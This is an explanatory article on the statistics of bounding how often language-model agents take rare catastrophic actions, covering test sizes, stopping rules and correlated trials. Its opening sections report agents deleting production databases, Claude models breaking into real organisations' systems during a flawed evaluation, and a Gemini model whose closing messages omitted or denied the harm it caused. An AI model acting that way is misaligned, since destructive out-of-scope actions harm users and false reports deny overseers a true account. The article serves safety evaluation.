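# How many tests it takes to bound rare catastrophic actions by language-model agents

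## What it means to bound the frequency of a catastrophic action

Language-model agents are programs that let a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, choose which tools to use and act on the results. They edit code, run shell commands, send mail and make payments, often with nobody watching each step. Occasionally an agent does something that nobody can undo. To learn how often that will happen, developers can run the agent many times in advance, count these actions, and use the count to calculate an upper bound, which is the highest the true frequency could plausibly be. This is difficult mainly because the bound has to be very small. An action too rare to appear in ordinary tests can still happen daily once a product has millions of users.

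One example of a catastrophic action is a coding agent deleting a production database (the live one that a company's customers depend on), which has happened more than once. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

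### Episodes, failures and graders

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action, however many actions it takes. For example, a user asks the coding agent to fix a broken search page, and the agent reads some files, edits a few, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. A failure is an episode in which the agent takes the catastrophic action, and the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as that action. For the database, a workable definition is that rows present in production at the start of the episode are gone at the end, and the task did not call for removing them.

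A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then applies the definition. A program that only searches the log for deletion commands misses cases. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), 63 of the 1,579 trials that lost data contained no successful command that matched the scorer's pattern for destructive ones. Nearly all of those 63 losses came from a write to the lost object or from a command that affected the whole server. The agent's own account is less reliable still. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. They instead used code to inspect the final state of the environment. For a database, this check takes little effort and is hard to fool.

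The same team rebuilt the Replit incident offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database, and their setup step recreates one of its tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix erases 1,206 production records. Agents built on current models did this in about half of their sessions. In a control where the tests use a temporary database, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

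### What a failure probability belongs to

The failure probability, *p*, is the chance that an episode from a stated distribution of tasks is a failure. In symbols,

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim A(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,C(x,y) = 1\,\right]$$

Here *x* is a task and its environment, picked at random from the distribution *D*; *y* is everything the agent *A* does on that task; and *C* is the grader, which returns 1 for a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses nearly the same expression, with a "catastrophe detector" in place of *C*.

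The failure rate *p* depends on every term in the formula, not only on the agent, so a rate reported without its task mix means very little. In the Replit rebuild, the user's request stays the same, but one change in how the tests reach a database lowers the rate from about half to a level too low to detect in 15 sessions. Across their 108 replications of reported incidents, Wang and colleagues attribute 75% of the variance in harm rate to differences between replications and 2% to differences between models. The five models were all recent ones from large developers, so the 2% probably understates how much the choice of model can matter.

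*A* includes the model, the prompt, the tools, the program around the model, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. Strictly, changing the temperature gives a new *p* to bound, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate intervals for a model's harm probability at two temperature settings.

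### Possible, estimated, bounded

One confirmed case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Estimating its rate requires counting both failures and episodes. Claiming that the rate is below some limit also requires an allowance for chance.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations after a misconfiguration had left its supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. These six runs show that the action is possible and give an estimated rate of about one in 23,500. The standard calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about one in 12,000. That bound assumes independent trials of a single agent. The runs don't meet this assumption, because four of the six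 were the same exercise against the same company, and the six involved three different models.

Anthropic later found a seventh run in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further case as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, but they are consistent because the second is measured over a far broader *D*.

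Deliberately searching for failures can show only whether they are possible. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, an input that makes a model fail does not by itself establish how often the model fails. A clean record, meaning a set of test episodes with no failures, can support an upper bound on the failure rate, but it cannot show that failure is impossible, and the naive estimate it yields, zero, is not useful. The upper bound is not an estimate of the rate either, because every rate from zero up to the bound is compatible with a clean record.

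### What 95% confidence means

Take the 15 clean control sessions again. An agent that wiped the table in 20% of its episodes would get through 15 in a row without doing so about 3.5% of the time, since 0.8<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.035. If the true rate were that high, the record would be a fluke. At a true rate of 10% the same record would turn up about 21% of the time, which is no fluke at all. In between, at 18%, a clean run of 15 happens exactly 5% of the time, and that is the 95% upper bound. (Wang and colleagues use an approximate formula, which gives about 20%.)

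When the record contains failures, the reasoning carries over to "this many failures or fewer". *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies that come out of reinforcement learning, defines the bound as the value of *p* that solves

$$P(X \le k;\, p) = \delta$$

where *X* is the number of failures in a test of the given size, *k* is the number that actually occurred, and δ is the accepted risk of error, here 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. The one-in-12,000 figure for Anthropic's runs comes from it, with *k* = 6.

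The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If many testers apply it to many agents, at most 5% of them will publish a bound below the true failure probability of the agent they tested. This does not mean that a particular agent has a 95% probability of being under its bound. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 agents, each of which deletes the database in a quarter of its episodes. About 13 of them will complete 15 episodes without a deletion. For each of those 13, the developer will report with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 18%, and will be wrong every time. These errors make up only 1.3% of the 1,000 tests, well within the 5% that the procedure allows. Calculating the probability that a particular agent is under its bound also requires some prior knowledge of how dangerous such agents tend to be.

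*CORE-RL* stresses that the confidence level and the limit are separate choices. The confidence level deals with luck in sampling, while the limit sets how much risk is tolerable. Being 99.9% sure that an agent deletes fewer than one database in a hundred would not be reassuring, because that limit is too high.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) gives a well-worded bound from another field. It tested software that turns plain-English specifications into formal system models, and all 604 test cases ended without an error. The paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence, for cases drawn from the mixture of cases and models it tested, and explicitly warns against extending this bound to arbitrary inputs.

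### Why the limits have to be so low

A failure probability of one in a million sounds negligible. At a million episodes a day it means one expected failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is a different quantity,

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

because some days bring two or three failures and about 37% of days bring none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same numbers and treat the two quantities as roughly equal, an approximation that works only while the expected number stays well below one. At a constant million episodes a day, and with independent episodes, the arithmetic runs as follows.

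| Failure probability per episode | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% |

A million episodes a day is a plausible assumption. Angell and colleagues estimate that language models receive billions of queries a day, though a query is usually much smaller than an episode. Yang and colleagues consider a future in which more than a billion people run agents at once, where even a failure rate of one in a billion would produce many failures.

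Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) exclude safety from the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still score well on average.

### Per action, per episode, per hour

A rate needs a unit, such as per action or per episode. If each action of the coding agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the database, an episode of 200 actions has about a one-in-5,000 chance. Conversely, a limit of one in a million per episode requires a limit of about one in 200 million per action. Both conversions assume that the risk is spread over the actions. If several dangerous actions tend to occur in the same episode, fewer episodes fail for the same number of dangerous actions, and one in 5,000 is the most the rate per episode could be.

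Episodes vary widely in length. A median session in the experiments by Wang and colleagues lasted 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model, while the runs in which Claude attacked real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. This variation makes failure rates per episode hard to compare with rates in other industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that finishes an episode every six minutes and fails once in a million episodes has one failure per 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times aviation's target.

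The unit matters even more when the harm takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, each of which an agent has attempted ten times in testing without success. It calculates how many attempts the agent can make in use while its chance of completing the whole task remains at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. For the same test record, the formula allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has already passed.

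### Variation over inputs and over outputs

The probability *p* reflects randomness in both which task comes up and what the model does with it. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same task can go differently on a second run. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of failure on a fixed task *x*, then *p* is the average of *q*(*x*) over the task distribution.

Two coding agents can both have *p* equal to one in a million for different reasons. The first deletes the database whenever it meets a particular configuration file, which occurs in one task in a million, and never otherwise. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting it on any task. A tester who runs a single ordinary task a million times has a 63% chance of catching the second agent and practically no chance of catching the first. A tester who runs a million fresh tasks once each has a 63% chance of catching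 either. Counting failures on fresh tasks therefore doesn't require a theory about which tasks are dangerous, whereas cleverer methods usually do.

Tests that check only one output per input can miss rare harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Their method and that of Yang and colleagues both hold the input fixed and estimate *q*(*x*). Other work, which Yang and colleagues review, varies the input and always takes the model's most probable next token. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request can shift *q*(*x*) by several orders of magnitude, so tests of a deployed agent need to vary the input as well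 as sample many outputs.

In the incident replications, harm seems to depend mostly on the task rather than on chance. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and had the same model repeat its choice at the harmful step five times. They classed only 14 sessions as rare slips, in which the model mostly chose differently on the reruns. But they had originally run most scenarios only three times per model, which mainly finds scenarios where harm is common. A slip that happens once in 100,000 episodes would hardly ever appear in such a sample.

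### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation of an upper bound assumes that episodes are independent, but four break-ins from one repeated exercise carry less information than four unrelated ones would. It also assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct, so a deletion the grader misses makes the agent look safer than it is. Finally, the bound applies only to the test distribution. Anthropic acknowledges that before the break-ins it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. More runs of the old exercises would not have bounded what its models did in that one.

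## How many failure-free episodes a given limit needs

Suppose the developer of the coding agent wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent deletes a production database in fewer than one episode in a million. The simplest test is to run a fixed number of episodes and pass the agent if none is a failure. For this limit, the test needs about three million episodes.

### The rule of three

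An agent with failure probability *p* gets through one episode without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* episodes in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The test has to make it unlikely that an agent above the limit, $p_0$, gets through. The more dangerous an agent is, the smaller its chance of a clean record, so the hardest case is an agent right at the limit. The developer therefore needs an *n* for which

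$$(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha$$

where α is the accepted risk of error, here 5%. Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>), which is negative and so flips the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

For one in a million the right-hand side is 2,995,730.8, so the developer needs 2,995,731 clean episodes.

When *p*<sub>0</sub> is small, ln(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) is almost exactly −*p*<sub>0</sub>, so the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ ln(1/α)/*p*<sub>0</sub>. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*<sub>0</sub>. Equivalently, *n* failure-free episodes support an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure probability, which statisticians call the rule of three.

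The rule became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. They restrict it to series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients it gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with the exact bound of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks quickly as the series grows. Drug companies also use the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want them to apply it when a side effect is discovered only after a drug is on sale, even though 3/*n* can then overstate how common the side effect is.

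This table gives the exact number of clean episodes up to a limit of one in a million, and rounded numbers beyond it.

| Limit | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
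| 1 in 10 million | 23.0 million | 30.0 million | 46.1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 300 million | 461 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.30 billion | 3.00 billion | 4.61 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires 54% more failure-free episodes, while making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility company that offered to show its regulator that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The company planned to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, but 4,603, the entry for 1 in 1,000 at 99%, would have been enough. Limits in safety engineering seldom go much lower for systems of this kind. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating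 Critical Software*, works through the levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The strictest level for a function that acts only on demand is one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 failure-free demands to show at 95% confidence. A popular agent needs a stricter limit because it runs far more often than a reactor has to shut down in an emergency. For functions that run continuously, the strictest level is one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that by testing alone takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

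Statistics software often gives an upper bound larger than 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* episodes. By default, most packages compute a two-sided 95% interval, which reserves 2.5% for the possibility that the true rate is below the interval. With no failures, the interval starts at zero, so the true rate can't be below it, but reserving that 2.5% still raises the upper bound to 3.69/*n*. A one-sided 95% bound, which gives 3/*n*, is the better choice when only an upper bound is needed.

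### When some episodes fail

A single deletion in three million episodes ends the simple test, but it does not make the record worthless. The Clopper–Pearson bound, introduced above for Anthropic's break-ins, covers any number of failures *k*. For rare failures the calculation depends only on *m* = *np*<sub>0</sub>, the number of failures that an agent at the limit would have on average, and the condition becomes

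$$e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2!} + \dots + \frac{m^k}{k!}\right) = \alpha$$

With no failures (*k* = 0), *m* = 3.00, which is the rule of three again. With one failure, the equation is e<sup>−*m*</sup>(1 + *m*) = 0.05, which gives *m* = 4.74. Two failures give 6.30, three give 7.75, and six, as in Anthropic's runs, give 11.84. Each value of *m* replaces the 3 in 3/*n*.

A developer who completes the planned 2,995,731 episodes and finds one deletion can still report a 95% upper bound of 4.74/2,995,731, or about 1.6 in a million. To report a bound of one in a million with one failure, the developer would have to plan a test of 4.74 million episodes from the start.

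*CORE-RL* tabulates the same progression for a much looser limit of 5% at 90% confidence. The test needs 45 episodes if none fails, 77 with one failure, 105 with two and 132 with three. With 100 failures it needs 2,275, and the observed failure rate is then 4.4%, not far under the limit. As the number of episodes grows, the upper bound gets closer to the observed rate, so a long enough test can show that an agent is under the limit even if it is only slightly under. A developer with 45 episodes and no failures can certify only the 5% limit, far above the observed rate of zero.

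### What it takes to pass

The calculation so far protects users from a dangerous agent that passes the test by luck, but the developer worries that a safe agent will fail it by chance. In a test of *n* = 3/*p*<sub>0</sub> episodes, an agent whose true failure probability is *r* times lower than the limit has a chance of about e<sup>−3/*r*</sup> of finishing without a failure.

If the coding agent deletes the database once in two million episodes, half the rate the limit allows, it will fail the test 78% of the time. It has to be about 4 times safer than the limit to have an even chance of passing, and about 58 times safer, or one deletion in 58 million episodes, to have a 95% chance. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the agent is over the limit.

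A safe agent is much more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few failures than one that allows none, and an agent whose failure rate is at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing. The table below assumes that the developer sets the number of allowed failures before the first episode.

| Failures tolerated | Episodes for a limit of one in a million | Times safer than the limit for a 95% chance of passing | Times safer for an even chance |
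|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 58 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 13 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 16.96 million | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The first extra failure is the best bargain. For 58% more episodes, the margin that the agent needs drops from 58 to 13.

Even one failure may be unacceptable in practice. In the reactor case, Littlewood and Wright explain, the regulator would not license software with a known fault, however good the statistics were, so every failure had to lead to a repair and a new test. That rule suits ordinary software, where a failure usually points to a fault that an engineer can find and remove. It suits language-model agents less well, because a deletion may have come from an unlikely draw during text generation, with no faulty line to correct. Tolerating such a deletion in a large test is a reasonable way to measure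 how unlikely the draw was. If the deletion has a clear trigger, though, few developers would want to ship the agent with that trigger in place.

### Bounding a rate and estimating it

A developer can use a bound to check whether the failure rate is low enough. Sometimes the developer needs to estimate the rate itself, for instance to tell whether a new version is safer than the old one, and this takes far more episodes.

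Suppose the developer estimates the rate as the number of failures divided by *n*. The standard error, the typical distance between this estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As a fraction of *p* it is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$. For a standard error of 10% of the rate, *np* has to be 100, so

$$n \approx \frac{100}{p}$$

At a failure rate of one in a million, this takes 100 million episodes, 33 times as many as the failure-free test needs, and about 100 of them will end in a deletion. The 95% interval will still extend about 20% either side of the estimate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for a failure rate of one in 100,000 and get 10 million runs.

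Estimating a failure rate also requires observing some failures. Kim and colleagues measured how often language models get simple maths problems wrong, and they had to leave out combinations of model and problem type that produced too few errors to measure. On one problem type with enough errors, they estimated failure rates of 0.025% for one model and 0.061% for another. An upper bound of 0.1% on each rate would have been correct but would not have shown the difference between them.

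The standard error also gives a misleading bound when a test has no failures. The estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the textbook interval runs from zero to zero, which would mean the agent never fails. *CORE-RL* rejects this kind of interval for its certificates because it misses the true rate far too often when that rate is close to zero.

### Looking at the results before deciding when to stop

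All the bounds so far assume that the developer fixes the number of episodes in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, a confidence interval's guarantee holds at the planned number of queries and can fail if the results influence when testing stops. A developer with three million episodes to run may be strongly tempted to let the results decide when to stop.

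In the crudest case, the coding agent deletes a database during the test, and the developer discards the batch and runs new ones with the same agent until one comes out clean. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one batch and a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14. Littlewood and Wright give the general result that any system, whatever its true failure probability, will eventually pass if the tester repeats the test often enough. If the developer abandons each batch at its first failure, an agent at the limit will reach a clean run of three million episodes after 19 million episodes on average. Reporting "three million episodes since the last failure" amounts to the same procedure.

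A subtler version keeps every episode and every failure but extends the test when the agent fails. The developer plans three million episodes, but continues to 4.74 million if there is one failure, 6.30 million if there are two, and 7.75 million if there are three. The Clopper–Pearson bound is correct for a single test of any of these sizes, but the extensions give the agent four chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing with no extensions, 7.6% with up to one, 9.4% with up to two, and 10.8% with up to three. With no cap on extensions, it is certain to pass eventually. *CORE-RL* recommends something close to this when it advises testers to add episodes adaptively as long as certification still looks feasible, but its bound does not account for adding episodes this way.

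A developer can safely end the three-million-episode test at the first deletion and declare that the agent has failed, because this cannot let a dangerous agent pass. A dangerous agent becomes more likely to pass if the developer uses the results to give it another chance.

### Changing the agent after a failure

Most developers would instead investigate the deletion, fix its cause, and ask how much of the old record still counts. Suppose the deletion came in episode 1,800,000 of the planned 2,995,731. After fixing the problem and running the remaining 1.2 million episodes, a developer might be tempted to report three million episodes with no *unfixed* failures.

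An example shows why the bound no longer holds. An agent has 5,000 different triggers for deletion, each of which appears in one episode in a billion. Its failure probability is therefore five in a million per episode, five times the limit. In three million episodes it will fail about 15 times, almost certainly on 15 different triggers. The developer fixes all 15 triggers perfectly and removes the failures from the record, which then shows none. The agent still has 4,985 triggers, and its failure probability has fallen by only 0.3%. Any agent can get a clean record this way, because the developer fixes and then discards every failure the test was meant to count.

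The fix also makes a different agent, with its own failure probability, and the first 1.8 million episodes tested the old one. A filter that blocks one deletion command may lead the agent to try a different one. In some cases, old episodes still count. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that after a change such as a stricter safety gate, a sufficiently detailed log can establish the outcome of episodes in which the new rule would have acted exactly as the old one did, provided that nothing else has changed. After retraining, it is safest to restart the count from zero.

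Even resetting the count after every fix is less cautious than it looks. If the developer always demands the same three million failure-free episodes and the fixes do nothing, this is the same as rerunning the test until a batch passes. Littlewood and Wright object to the reset for a related reason. A failure early in the first test is evidence that the whole system is less reliable, and starting over discards that evidence.

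They propose counting both the old episodes and the old failures after a repair. For the reactor software, a record with one failure has to reach 6,635 demands in total. A failure on the 1,000th demand means another 5,635 failure-free demands after the repair, more than the 4,602 that their version of the original test required. A failure on the last demand of that test, the 4,602nd, would mean another 2,033. For the coding agent, the total at 95% is 4.74 million episodes, so a deletion in episode 1.8 million means another 2.94 million without a failure.

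This rule is sensible, but it assumes that the repair made nothing worse. Littlewood and Wright explicitly set aside the possibility that a fix introduces a new fault. The rule also relies on a Bayesian reading of the result, in which the tester states in advance how plausible each failure rate is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because Bayesian conclusions do not depend on why the tester stopped, though they do depend on that prior judgement. If the developer instead wants to cap how often agents at the limit pass, the rule passes too many of them, as the extended test does, because its thresholds are almost the same.

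### Planning for more than one chance

Testers can fix this by deciding beforehand on all the ways the agent may pass and making their combined risk 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the general principle for their own certificates, which is that a rule needs its own calibration if it can also certify after a failure or if the tester picks it after seeing results.

For a plan with one extension the calibration is easy. The agent passes if it has no failures after *m*<sub>1</sub> million episodes. If it has exactly one, the test continues, and the agent passes if there is no second failure by *m*<sub>2</sub> million. An agent at the limit of one in a million passes with probability

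$$e^{-m_1} + m_1 e^{-m_2}$$

where the first term is the chance of a clean start and the second the chance of one early failure followed by none. Giving each term 2.5% yields *m*<sub>1</sub> = 3.69 and *m*<sub>2</sub> = 4.99. Compared with the thresholds of 3.00 and 4.74 million in the improvised version, the price is 0.69 million episodes if all goes well and 0.25 million if there is one failure. In return, an agent with a true rate of one in ten million now passes 92% of the time, against 74% under the simple clean test.

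The same method works across repairs. The developer can allot 2.5% of risk to the first version of the agent, 1.25% to the second, 0.625% to the third and so on, a series that never adds up to more than 5%. The first version then needs 3.69 million clean episodes, the second 4.38 million and the third 5.08 million, each starting from zero. Each halving of the risk adds only 0.69 million episodes, so even a developer who expects many repairs can feasibly disclose them all. This schedule keeps the chance that *any* version over the limit ever passes at or below 5%, even if the fixes do nothing. *CORE-RL* similarly divides the permitted risk, in equal shares, when it certifies a policy under 9 to 15 different test conditions at once.

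### Bounds that hold at every moment

A developer who doesn't want to commit to a testing schedule can use an anytime-valid bound, which holds no matter when testing stops. These bounds are usually built from a betting game. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives the general form, which is much simpler when failures are rare.

The tester starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is *p*<sub>0</sub> or more. Before each episode the tester stakes a fraction *b* of the current fortune on the agent not failing, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly *p*<sub>0</sub>. After *n* episodes the fortune is

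$$W_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + b\,(p_0 - y_t)\bigr)$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if episode *t* was a failure and 0 otherwise. Each clean episode multiplies the fortune by 1 + *bp*<sub>0</sub>, a tiny gain. Each failure wipes out nearly the whole stake. If the true rate really is *p*<sub>0</sub> or higher, the bets do not make money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says that the fortune then has at most a one-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. So the developer can check after every episode and certify the agent, at 95% confidence, as soon as the fortune gets there. With *k* failures on the record that happens at

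$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20 + k\,\ln\frac{1}{1-b}}{b\,p_0}$$

The next table compares two stake sizes with fixed-size tests, for a limit of one in a million. Entries are in millions of episodes.

| Failures on the record | Fixed-size test planned for that many | Anytime-valid, stake of 80% | Anytime-valid, stake of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.74 | 5.99 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 5.76 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 7.77 | 8.76 |
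| 3 | 7.75 | 9.78 | 10.15 |

With a stake of 100%, the game is equivalent to the rule of three. The fortune reaches 20 after 2,995,731 clean episodes, and a single failure permanently reduces it to zero. With smaller stakes, the fortune takes more clean episodes to reach 20 but can recover from failures. A stake of 80% requires about a quarter more episodes than the fixed-size tests.

The extra episodes allow testing to continue after a failure. An agent three times safer than the limit fails the simple clean test 63% of the time. With an 80% stake, the tester's fortune grows in the long run, and the agent is certain to pass eventually, after 11.4 million episodes on average. This long-run growth stops when the agent's true failure rate is about half the limit. Above that rate, an acceptable agent may never pass, and the developer would need smaller stakes and a larger budget.

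*CITE* (2026) compared an anytime-valid method with a fixed-size method, which does not permit early stopping, on real model outputs. The task was to decide from repeated samples which answer a model favours, and the anytime-valid method certified at most 8.7 percentage points fewer cases. The events in that task are common, so the figure doesn't carry over to catastrophic actions, where the choice of method matters much more. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an anytime-valid bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin of error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* regardless of how rare the failures are. This is adequate when the limit is a few percent, but for a limit of one in a million the formula requires about 3.7 trillion failure-free episodes.

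The consequences of the database deletion in episode 1,800,000 depend on which plan the coding agent's developer chose before the first episode. Under the simple clean test, the agent has failed. Under the plan with one extension, it needs another 3.19 million episodes without a deletion. Under the betting scheme with an 80% stake, the deletion cuts the fortune from 4.2 to 0.84, and the agent needs 3.96 million more clean episodes to raise it to 20. If the developer repairs the agent instead, and had set up the shrinking risk allowance for successive versions in advance, the repaired agent starts from zero and must complete 4.38 million clean episodes.

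## Shared causes, missed failures and the number of trials that count

Three million episodes without a recorded deletion support an upper limit of one in a million on the deletion rate only if the episodes are independent and the grader would have noticed a deletion. Neither is safe to assume, and either correlated episodes or missed deletions can raise the number of episodes needed many times over.

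### Many runs of few scenarios

A realistic scenario for the coding agent needs a repository, a working database and a plausible task. Building one takes far more effort than rerunning it, so a developer might build 3,000 scenarios and run the agent 1,000 times on each.

Suppose there are *s* scenarios with *m* runs each, and score every run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Two runs on the same scenario have a correlation ρ, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, while runs on different scenarios are independent. The total score for one scenario then contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)[*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ]. Adding up the *s* scenarios and dividing by (*ms*)<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

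$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{ms}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Without the bracket, this is the variance for *ms* independent episodes. The bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective number of trials:

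$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{ms}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

All *ms* episodes count if ρ = 0, but only *s* count if ρ = 1, because all runs on the same scenario then have the same outcome.

The correlation depends on how the failures are spread over scenarios. If *q*(*x*) is the failure probability on scenario *x*, then

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(q(x)\bigr)}{p(1-p)}$$

Of the two agents compared earlier, the one that reacts to a particular configuration file has ρ = 1, and the one with the same tiny risk on every task has ρ = 0.

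The table below shows the effect of the correlation when 3,000 scenarios are each run 1,000 times without a failure. The last column applies the rule of three to the effective number of trials.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of trials | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 273,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
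| 0.1 | 101 | 29,700 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 5,990 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number of trials by more than nine tenths. Repeating each scenario more often does not help much, because the effective number can never exceed *s*/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, 3,000 scenarios give at most 30,000 effective trials, however often the agent runs them.

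The correction is necessary only because the 3,000 scenarios represent a much larger population of tasks. A developer who wanted the average failure rate on exactly those scenarios could count every repeat as a trial. Similarly, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers to the same prompt as independent trials. Broadwater warns that the stated uncertainty may still be too small, since temporary server conditions could affect many answers at once.

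### How strongly runs correlate in practice

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation for ordinary right and wrong answers, mostly with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. At a correlation of 0.30, 3,000 scenarios with 1,000 runs each would count as about 10,000 independent trials. On GAIA, GPT-5 had a higher correlation than the older GPT-4o at every level of difficulty. If harmful actions follow the same pattern, repeated runs of more capable agents will add less information.

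Correlation can also greatly reduce the effective number of trials in smaller experiments. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines which people language models mention, collected 2,400 responses at about 20 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger on one test and 1.10 times larger on another. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3 and 1.2.

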